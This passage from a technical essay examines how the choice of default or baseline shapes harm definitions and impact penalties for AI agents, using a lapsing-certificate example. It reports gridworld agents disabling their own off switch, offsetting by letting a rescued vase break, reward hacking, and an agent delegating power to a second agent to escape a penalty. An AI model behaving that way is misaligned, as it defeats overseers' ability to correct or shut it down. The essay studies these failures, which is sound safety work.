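Beckers and colleagues' own definition counts prescribing the drug as harming the patient, which is the result they want. The reaction leaves the patient below any plausible default utility, and not prescribing the drug would have led to a better outcome.

Richens and colleagues reply that they never said default actions were harmless. A default is only a point of comparison, and any action is trivially harmless compared with itself. They think that when we ask whether a treatment harmed a patient, we usually want to know what the treatment did, so we should compare it with no treatment. Under their model of treatment 2, half of the patients who die from the allergic reaction would have recovered untreated, so the harm to each patient who dies is 0.5.

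I think this reply works for people who investigate a death afterwards. They can ask whether the drug harmed the patient and then whether the doctor did worse than the guidelines required, using a different default for each question. But an agent that maximises V needs a default before it acts. If the designer makes following the guidelines the default, the harm penalty can never count against following them, however many patients have the reaction, as happened when treatment 2 was the default.

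A default utility similarly misses some harms, because nothing that leaves a person at or above it can count as harm. In one of Richens and colleagues' counterexamples, Bob has $1. Alice steals some money from his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with his original dollar, so if that is the default, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. Likewise, if an AI agent deleted a customer's files and an engineer restored them, the deletion would not count as harm.

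Richens and colleagues avoid this result by ignoring the path that runs through Eve's reaction. But the modeller then has to decide which paths to ignore, and Beckers and colleagues object that this allows too much freedom.

### Who has to provide the default utility

We can apply both definitions to the lapsing certificate. Suppose the customer's utility is 1 if the website is up and 0 if it is down, and the agent stays silent and the site goes down. Under the definition that uses a default action, the harm is 0 if the default is silence and 1 if it is renewal. If the default is to message a person who would renew the certificate half the time, the expected harm is 0.5.

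With a default utility of 1, the silence harmed the customer because the agent could have renewed the certificate. H2 lets us consider every alternative, so we can use a default utility without defining a null action, and we don't have to decide whether silence or a message counts as doing nothing.

The definition needs a standard of what people are entitled to expect, which a contract might supply. If the hosting company promises that the site will be up 99.9% of the time, the customer has agreed to almost nine hours of outages a year, and a three-hour outage may be within the promise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts Beckers and colleagues' definition as a starting point for safety specifications and describes the default utility as the expected or "normal" utility. This default would excuse an agent that has always provided poor service, as a frequency-based ordering would.

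The standard also doesn't specify who must meet it. Suppose another program on the server could have renewed the certificate and prevented the outage, but its job had nothing to do with certificates. The customer's utility is still below the default, so under this definition that program's inaction harmed the customer too.

Richens and colleagues make this objection with another story about golf clubs. Eve plans to rob Bob, but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice, who doesn't know about Eve's plan, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob, because giving him a club would have protected him.

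We could repair the definition by counting only the alternatives that an agent was supposed to take. Alice wasn't supposed to give away her clubs, and the other program wasn't supposed to renew certificates. But this brings back a default for the agent's behaviour, based on the agent's duties. Without the repair, using a default utility means we don't have to decide what counts as doing nothing, but it makes anyone who could have helped responsible for harm.

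### Doing nothing to someone

In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman argues for a default action defined without norms. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent done nothing to her.

Immerman reaches this view by rejecting three other baselines, including how well off the person was beforehand and what the agent would otherwise have done. The first fails when a treatment slows a patient's decline without stopping it, because the patient ends up worse off than before even though the treatment helped. The second fails when Knight chokes Phil but would have dismembered him if he hadn't been taking anger management classes. The choking leaves Phil better off than he would otherwise have been, so this baseline absurdly implies that it didn't harm him. Immerman concludes that the baseline should be neutral.

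The remaining candidate, the least that morality requires, fails as a baseline because an agent can do harm while meeting an obligation. Suppose a dog is about to attack a toddler, and the child's parent stops the dog by throwing a rock that injures it. The parent was obliged to throw the rock but still harmed the dog. Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent, so the baseline should describe what the agent does without reference to duty. This account also counts the allergic patient as harmed, because they would have been better off if the doctor had done nothing to them, whatever the guidelines required.

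Immerman's account has more trouble with an agent that is already caring for someone. Suppose an AI system releases a patient's insulin every day, and on Friday it stops. If the system had done nothing to the patient on Friday, the patient would also have received no insulin. On this account, stopping is therefore a failure to help rather than a harm.

Immerman accepts a similar verdict about neglect. If you are supposed to watch your niece at the beach, but ignore her and she drowns, you have done something terrible, though drowning her yourself would have been worse. Immerman suggests we can call neglect very wrong without calling it harm. This view of harm is defensible, but telling an AI carer only to avoid harm in this sense would give it no reason to keep caring for the patient.

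Whether the system counts as harming the patient can also depend on engineering details that make no difference to the patient. If the system has to release each dose, it does nothing when it stops, so it doesn't count as harming the patient. It does count as harming the patient if it has set a pump to run by itself and then switches the pump off, because switching it off is an action.

The verdict also depends on the period assessed, because Immerman compares the action with doing nothing over the same stretch of time. Suppose the system replaced a human nurse on Monday and stopped on Friday. If we assess only Friday, it did no harm by stopping. But if we treat the whole week as one action, the system harmed the patient, because doing nothing would have left the nurse in place. Immerman's account has no rule for where one action ends and the next begins.

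"Doing nothing" also needs interpretation, since even breathing slightly affects other people in the room. Immerman leaves open whether it means doing virtually nothing to the person or neither harming nor benefiting them. The second reading would be circular in a definition of harm for a machine, just as "have little impact" was circular as a norm. Both readings set a baseline for only one person. An agent could do nothing to one patient while doing many things to others, so the account doesn't single out one behaviour as the null action.

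### Defaults that move

In medicine, the default is often the standard of care, which changes as new treatments arrive. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use invented trials of tuberculosis treatments to show how this choice of default can go wrong. They rank the possible outcomes, from worst to best, as death, severely drug-resistant tuberculosis, less resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

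| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have severely resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have less resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, so a hospital that switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms will adopt them. At least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the hospital will switch again. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment.

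Sawant and Stensrud conclude that we should compare treatments by their expected utility. This prevents such circles, but the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. They give two sets of utilities that both respect the order of outcomes but rank the three treatments in opposite orders. Keeping the default fixed also prevents circles, because Richens and colleagues' V then gives each treatment a single score.

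Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend counterfactual comparisons against the charge of incoherence. They prove that preferences based on these comparisons can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they rank complete descriptions that include what would have happened under each option. They agree that preferences can form cycles when we compare each option with the other available options.

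One of their examples shows that the same probabilities and weights can lead to a sensible choice in one setting and an absurd one in another. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of people avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 avoid it under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 6/42 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who gives the rearrests that bail prevents half as much weight as those it causes should release people, since 3/42 is less than 5/42. But when the choice is between two games of Russian roulette, applying the same weights means choosing the one that kills 1 player in 6 over the one that kills 1 in 7.

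Koch and colleagues say that a utility function has to suit its setting. The settings also seem to have different defaults. Release is a natural default for a judge, because locking someone up needs a justification, but neither game is a default for the player.

Harm can be defined without a fixed default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for any pair of actions. A person suffers harm if the action that is better on average turns out worse for her. An agent with many options then has a harm rate for every pair, and somebody still has to decide which comparisons matter.

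### A default for each action

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insurance that prices an AI agent's actions one at a time, before the agent takes them. The price, or toll, is the risk of loss if the agent acts minus the risk if it takes a "safe default" instead. Each kind of action has its own default, the least committing step that preserves the same intention:

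| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed change without making it |

The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the agent's operator can't pick the default that minimizes the measured harm after seeing the outcome. Defaults differ between actions, so nobody has to find one behaviour that counts as doing nothing in every situation. Someone still has to write the list, but a default for one action, such as "save a draft", is easier to agree on than a null action for the whole agent.

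The certificate agent's safe default for renewal might be to prepare it and ask a person for approval. If waiting for approval risks an outage, renewing without it may be safer. The toll is then negative, and Chen's scheme treats it as zero.

Setting a toll for silence is harder, because an action carries a toll only if its effects on the outside world differ from those of a null action, which the contract must also specify. If the contract defines silence as the null action, an agent that lets the certificate lapse pays no toll, however long the site stays down.

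## What the choice of default does to an impact penalty

With an impact penalty, the agent receives at each step

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, s′ is the baseline state, and d measures how far apart they are. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of impact. Krakovna and colleagues treat s′ and d as separate choices because each can cause a different kind of bad behaviour. The choice of default mainly affects s′.

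### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline, which caused the trouble in the sushi restaurant, is the world as it was when the agent began.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed it in 2017, meant a world in which nobody ever switches the agent on. Later papers mostly use a world in which the agent is on but always chooses the no-op. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that these differ, since an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. Suppose an engineer renewed the certificates by hand before the company bought its agent. If nobody had switched the agent on, the engineer would have renewed this one too and the site would be up. If the agent is on but does nothing, the engineer assumes it is handling the renewal,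 so nobody renews the certificate and the site goes down.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, keeps everything the agent has done so far and replaces only its latest action with the no-op. Comparing the two resulting worlds right away would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls off the end and breaks, the baseline includes the break too. Designers therefore predict how each world would develop if the agent did nothing from then on, and compare these predictions, which are called inaction rollouts.

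### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring d by the options that an agent's action closes off. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ = 1, R is simply the probability of ever reaching y. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set S:

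d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

A room with two vases that the agent can break but not mend has four possible states. With γ = 1, an agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4. A simpler measure, based on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for breaking the first vase, so breaking the second adds no penalty.

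Turner and colleagues' attainable utility measure replaces the states with a list of goals. It averages how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, usually counting gains as well as losses.

In a later revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on simple learning agents in small grids:

| Grid | Bad behaviour | Choices that led to it |
|---|---|---|
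| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | Starting-state baseline, with relative reachability or attainable utility |
| Vase | Rescuing a vase from the belt, collecting the reward, then putting it back to break | Inaction baseline, with most measures |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | The simpler measure, with any baseline |
| Off switch | Disabling the agent's own off switch | Inaction baseline, with relative reachability or attainable utility counting only losses |

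In the vase grid, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing. An agent that has rescued the vase therefore receives a penalty at every later step while it stays intact, and can end the penalty by letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call letting it break after the rescue offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do this because the agent receives the penalty for the rescue only once. Agents using this baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in the first three grids. Krakovna and colleagues did not test the baseline in the off-switch grid.

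These experiments were a proof of concept. The agents had a perfect simulator to work out what the no-op would do, and exact relative reachability compares too many pairs of states to be usable outside a grid. The experimenters also chose λ for each penalty by scoring the agents' behaviour against the designer's true preferences, and a designer would not have that score in practice.

### The certificate in hours

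Suppose that a certificate is due and we measure impact only by how long the website is down. If the agent renews, the site is down for 0 hours. If it stays silent, the site is down for 10 hours, until an engineer notices. If it messages a person, they renew the certificate after 2 hours. Let the penalty be the absolute difference in hours from the baseline:

| Default | Penalty for renewing | Penalty for silence | Penalty for messaging |
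|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (10 hours) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Renewal (0 hours) | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Messaging (2 hours) | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The agent's default always has a penalty of zero, so an agent that only minimized the penalty would do whatever the designer had defined as doing nothing.

The task reward can outweigh this, but then the designer has to find a suitable λ. Suppose the agent earns 5 for renewing carefully and nothing for silence or a message. It can also renew hastily, which earns 6 but deletes a log file the customer needs, and the deletion adds 1 to the penalty. If silence is the default, the agent's total is

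- 5 − 10λ for careful renewal
- 6 − 11λ for hasty renewal
- 0 for silence.

The agent renews hastily if λ is below about 0.55 and does nothing if λ is above that. It never renews carefully, because careful renewal scores higher than hasty renewal only when λ is above 1, and at that point doing nothing scores higher than both. If renewal is the default, any λ above 1 makes the agent renew carefully, because careful renewal keeps its full reward of 5. If messaging is the default, λ has to be between 1 and 2.5.

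Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* warns that a single step down can turn an agent that does nothing into an unsafe one. With silence as the default here, smaller steps wouldn't help, because no value of λ makes the agent both useful and safe.

The designer could instead penalize only losses, meaning extra hours of outage:

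| Default | Penalty for renewing | Penalty for silence | Penalty for messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (10 hours) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renewal (0 hours) | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Messaging (2 hours) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The agent is no longer penalized for keeping the site up. Even with silence as the default, it will now renew carefully if λ is above 1. But the penalty no longer counts the outage. If the agent's task reward came from answering customers' emails, and renewing took time away from that, the agent would let the certificate lapse and incur no penalty.

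Counting only losses causes another problem in the off-switch grid. If the agent did nothing there, the switch would end its run. Disabling the switch leaves the agent with more options than the baseline, and this gain is not penalized. Penalizing gains as well stopped the agent from disabling the switch, though Krakovna and colleagues note that it also discourages an agent from making improvements people want.

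### When the default is to rest

With a motionless default, an impact penalty does not count harms that the agent's inaction would cause. For example, if the agent is driving on a winding road, the penalty for spilling coffee in the car is small because the baseline already includes a crash. If the penalty counts every difference from the baseline, it also penalizes the agent for keeping the car on the road.

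Comparing the outcome with inaction from the start of the journey helps only if the car was parked at that point. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that if the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, the car is already moving, so the inaction baseline also includes a crash. An expert could write a safe driving policy to use as the baseline, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. The paper concludes that designers need a way to find safe baselines before they can use impact penalties for tasks that require continuous control.

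A default of doing nothing suits a cleaning robot, because leaving a room alone usually makes it no worse. This default fits less well the more people rely on the agent. If an agent has taken over renewing certificates and the engineer who used to renew them has stopped checking, the agent's inaction does more damage in its second year than on its first day, but the penalty for inaction is zero both times.

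### When the default is the usual behaviour

Turner has suggested training a simpler policy (a rule for choosing actions) and using its choice in each situation as the stepwise baseline. The main agent would then improve on a crude but competent version of itself. For a car, the simple policy might follow the road, so the baseline would no longer include the crash.

With this default, an agent can repeat any fault in the simple policy without penalty. If the policy skips renewals because of a bug, the baseline is 10 hours of outage, so an agent that repeats the bug receives no penalty. An agent that corrects the bug receives a penalty of 10 if every difference from the baseline counts.

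Developers of language models already use something similar. As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains, training from human feedback commonly includes a penalty for departing from a base policy, π₀, which is the model before this training. The trained policy π maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the trained model produces, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the trained model and the base model. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as the trained model produces more outputs that the base model rarely produces.

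*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, and training leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. This makes it easy to see what happens to old faults. Suppose the base model renews 20% of due certificates and stays silent about the rest, and that it deletes the log file in one renewal out of ten. The reward is 1 for a renewal and 0 for silence, and takes no account of the log file. With β = 0.2, the trained model renews

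0.2 × e⁵ / (0.2 × e⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 97%

of the certificates. It still deletes the log file in one renewal out of ten, so deletions rise from 2% of cases to nearly 10%. The fault has spread along with the behaviour it belongs to, and the KL penalty has done nothing to separate them.

A KL penalty against a reference policy also differs from the other baselines because it measures how unusual an output is, regardless of its effects. A familiar command that deletes a database can incur a smaller penalty than an odd turn of phrase in an email. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) moves closer to an impact penalty by comparing how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state and take each action there. In its experiments, this kind of penalty could prevent reward hacking while still allowing improvement. The paper counts an agent as reward hacking if optimizing an imperfect reward makes it do worse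 than the reference policy on the true reward. The reference policy is therefore the standard for harm as well as the default, so an agent that merely matches a bad reference policy does not count as reward hacking.

A reference policy may not restrain an agent well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a base model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. They proved that keeping an advanced agent close to such a predictor does not reliably control it, and found evidence from training a language model that this could matter in practice. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) identifies a different problem, which is that the pull towards the base model has to be weak for the agent to improve much, and a weak pull also allows the agent to become much worse.

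Some developers move the reference during training. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the current best model as the reference in its experiments, because penalizing departures from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly. Moving the reference changes what counts as usual. If we train the certificate agent with β = 1 and reset the reference to the resulting model after each round, the share of certificates it renews rises from 20% to 40% in the first round, then to 65% and 83% in the next two. That increase is desirable, but a harmful habit that earned the same reward would spread just as fast, and the penalty would measure it only against the previous round's model.

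### When the default is what people expect

Rohin Shah has suggested that when people call something impactful, they compare it with what they expected the agent to do. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, other drivers have an enormous impact on you whenever they keep driving, because the comparison is with a world where they have all just fallen unconscious. Compared with what you expected, ordinary driving has almost no impact, and a driver who passed out would have a large one. Shah offered this as an account of how people use the word, and did not recommend it as a way to prevent catastrophes.

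A designer who used people's expectations to set the baseline would need to know what those expectations are, and even one person's may be unsettled. Expectations also adapt. If the agent often lets certificates lapse, its customers will learn to expect outages, and the baseline will move towards the agent's usual behaviour.

A duty gives a firmer default. If the agent's job is to renew, the baseline is 0 hours of outage and silence has the highest penalty. The designer wants that incentive, but it comes from a judgment about what the agent should do, which is the kind of judgment the penalty was meant to avoid. The designer could have put that judgment in the task reward and got the same result.

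The penalty still discourages the agent from deleting the log file, but only because we assumed that the default was a *careful* renewal. If the default is a hasty renewal that deletes the file, the agent's deletion is not penalized, and a penalty that counts every difference from the default penalizes the agent for leaving the file intact. Specifying the default as "renew" determines the hours of outage but not everything else that the penalty measures.

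### Jobs with two steps

Some problems with baselines appear only over several steps. Suppose the certificate is valid for months more, but the agent has to replace it because someone may have copied its secret key. The agent removes the old certificate and then installs the new one. The site has no downtime if the agent does both promptly, but it is down for 10 hours if the agent stops after the first step.

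Under the inaction baseline, we compare the final result with the site's staying up. Under the stepwise baseline, we compare each step with doing nothing at that step, using rollouts to predict the outage:

| Plan | Penalty under the inaction baseline | Penalty under the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the old certificate alone | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it, then install the new one | 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
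| Remove it, then stop | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10 for removing the certificate, because doing nothing afterwards would lead to an outage. The outage is then part of the baseline, so the agent receives another penalty of 10 for preventing it. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent receives no further penalty whether it finishes the job or abandons it.

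The inaction baseline gives the right incentive here, because installing the new certificate offsets the harm the agent began. But it gave the wrong incentive in the vase grid, where the agent offset the result it was supposed to achieve. A designer who wants the agent to clean up after itself therefore risks an agent that undoes its own work. The stepwise baseline prevents this only by removing the incentive to clean up.

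*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* argues that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on the effect's role in the task. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind might then knock over a vase in the house, we want the agent to close the door as it leaves, because opening it was only a means to the task. The agent that saves the vase on the conveyor belt should not undo that effect, because keeping the vase safe was the purpose of its task.

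In 2020, Krakovna and others proposed using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. The vase agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harmful effects of the completed task. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. An agent rewarded for as long as it keeps running has a reason to resist being switched off.

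The paper's own suggestion is to use a causal model. If we know which variable represents the goal, the variables that depend on it are the consequences of the task. The agent should leave those consequences alone but may undo its other effects. Causal models are useful here without default labels, but someone has to draw the model and mark the goal, and the paper leaves open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal variable.

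Armstrong also objects that the stepwise inaction baseline is inconsistent over time. An agent may prefer one plan now and a different one later, although it has learned nothing new. Suppose our agent compares whole plans with doing nothing from the present moment onwards. Before it starts, "remove and install" has a penalty of 0 and "remove and stop" has a penalty of 10, so if it has to remove the certificate, it intends to finish. Once it has removed the certificate, doing nothing means an outage. Finishing then has a penalty of 10 and stopping has a penalty of 0, so it now prefers to stop. Before starting, it would even give up some reward for a script that forced it to finish.

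An agent that adds up all the stepwise penalties in advance avoids this reversal. It compares 20 for finishing with 10 for stopping halfway, so if it removes the certificate at all, the penalty favours stopping halfway from the start, which is no better for the website.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that period. The certificate agent would finish its job if both steps fell within the same period. The method would miss harms that appear after the period ends, but it would not reward the agent for reversing changes that people had long relied on.

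### What a better default can cure

A better default would fix the failures on the road and in the two-step job. If the default for a half-finished job is to finish it, the rollout after removing the certificate ends with the site up. Removing it and installing the new one then each get a penalty of 0, while stopping gets a penalty of 10. The reversal disappears too, because finishing has the lower penalty both before and after the first step. A default of rescuing the vase and leaving it off the belt would likewise end the offsetting, but each of these defaults describes how to do the task properly.

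Even these defaults only partly solve the stepwise problem. If the agent deletes the log file on Monday, the missing file is part of Tuesday's baseline. A default of finishing the current job does not include restoring the file, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to restore it. This happens because the comparison restarts at every step, and a default would have to include repairing past damage to make up for it.

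Other failures have little to do with the default. The agent that pushed the box into a corner did so under all three baselines, because its measure gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction. In another example from *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste, compared with a plant that isn't running. It can reduce its penalty by switching from a reaction that releases a lot of harmless oxygen to one that releases a little poison. Changing the default won't fix this, because the measure itself has to distinguish poison from oxygen.

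Problems also arise in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable results, as with the weather. Almost anything the agent does there will lead to a world very different from the baseline. Either the agent then receives a large penalty for ordinary movements, or λ is so low that it receives little penalty for real damage. It might help to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, an idea that goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein.

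Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in measures of the agent's own power. Attainable utility penalizes an agent for becoming more able to achieve its goals, but the agent can build a second agent and let it gain the power instead. Because the measure covers only what the first agent can do, changing that agent's default would not bring the second under the penalty.

### Impact penalties since 2025

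Recent work still uses impact penalties, usually as one part of a larger system, and these systems use different defaults in place of inaction.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: defer to humans, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do its task. A corrigible agent is one that people can correct or shut down. Nayebi proves that, under the theory's assumptions, the higher objectives outweigh the task reward, and small errors in learning them lead to a bounded chance of failure.

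The fourth objective is a version of the attainable utility penalty. In Nayebi's one-step model, the null action is a symbol that by definition leaves the world exactly as it is. The agent cannot choose it, and can only act, wait for human approval or shut down. This definition makes the null action unique, but in a changing world the agent may have no option that matches it. If a certificate expires during the step, the world changes even if the agent does nothing. The baseline then behaves like the starting-state baseline, which would favour renewing the certificate but also taking the customer's sushi off the belt. The damage is limited because the agent puts deference first and waits for approval before doing either. Nayebi's multi-step model lets the designer include a no-op among the agent's ordinary actions, and leaves the no-op's effect to be defined for each application.

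Nayebi suggests that existing signals for honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that extending them to agents that use tools for hours will need richer data and new training methods. The certificate agent is one of these long-running agents.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents while they work, without retraining them. Several weaker models score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a baseline action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

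usefulness − λ × penalty

After each step, the software raises λ if the action did harm and lowers it otherwise, to bring the rate of harm to a level the user has chosen.

One test of this method used a text-based adventure game with no option to do nothing, so the baseline in each situation was the action with the fewest ethical violations. With a target of 10%, the agent's violation rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and its average reward fell only from 54 to 49. This is a good result for the method, but the default came directly from a judgment about ethics. In a separate test on software repairs, the baseline was the repair that had taken the agent the least effort, so the default was a small amount of work. Four different baselines in that test each kept the rate of harm within 1.1 percentage points of the target.

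The mathematical guarantee assumes that the baseline action does no harm. Suppose the baseline is silence, and the agent faces a series of certificates that are all due. Each time the agent stays silent, the site goes down and the software raises λ in response, which makes the agent more likely to stay silent. Once λ is high enough that the agent always stays silent, every certificate lapses and λ keeps rising. Overman and Bayati list the choice of baseline as a limitation of their method and note that it can be difficult in some domains.

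Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use no counterfactual baseline. They train agents with the usual reward for success, plus a penalty whenever a fixed rule detects a specific bad action, such as deleting files. One of their design rules is to "penalize *commission*, never omission". An agent could avoid a penalty on unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. When they trained agents with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, which they call the inaction trap.

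On a benchmark of real computer commands, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one trained only on success. It also took more productive actions, about 13 per attempt compared with 4, so it did not avoid violations simply by doing less. Both models solved only around a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment provides better evidence about avoiding damage than about avoiding it while remaining useful.

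The method still treats inaction as the default, because an agent that takes no action breaks no rule. The certificate agent's only reason to renew is the reward for success. Li and Shi add credit for fulfilling certain obligations, such as checking a condition before acting. A designer could also give credit for renewing a certificate that is due, but would have to write in that duty by hand too.

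Outside training, developers have mostly dealt with the side effects of language-model agents in other ways. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that look for risky actions in simulated tools, software that blocks calls that are hard to reverse, and advisory labels that mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive". With these labels, we can judge a particular tool call without a null action, since we can see that deleting a database is destructive without deciding what the agent would otherwise have done. But a label applies only when the agent calls the tool, so labels don't help with the silent certificate agent, which calls no tools.

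Marklund and colleagues use a baseline to define catastrophe instead of to train an agent. An outcome is detrimental if it is worse than the world without the agent, which includes harms as minor as a broken vase. To measure severity, they add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. An agent's performance is catastrophic to the extent that it falls from the value of the world without the agent towards this second value, undoing what people have built up. The certificate agent's outage would be detrimental if an engineer would otherwise have renewed the certificate, but it would be far from catastrophic. Both values depend on the designer's true preferences, so the definition is useful for analysing agents but still requires someone to say what people value.
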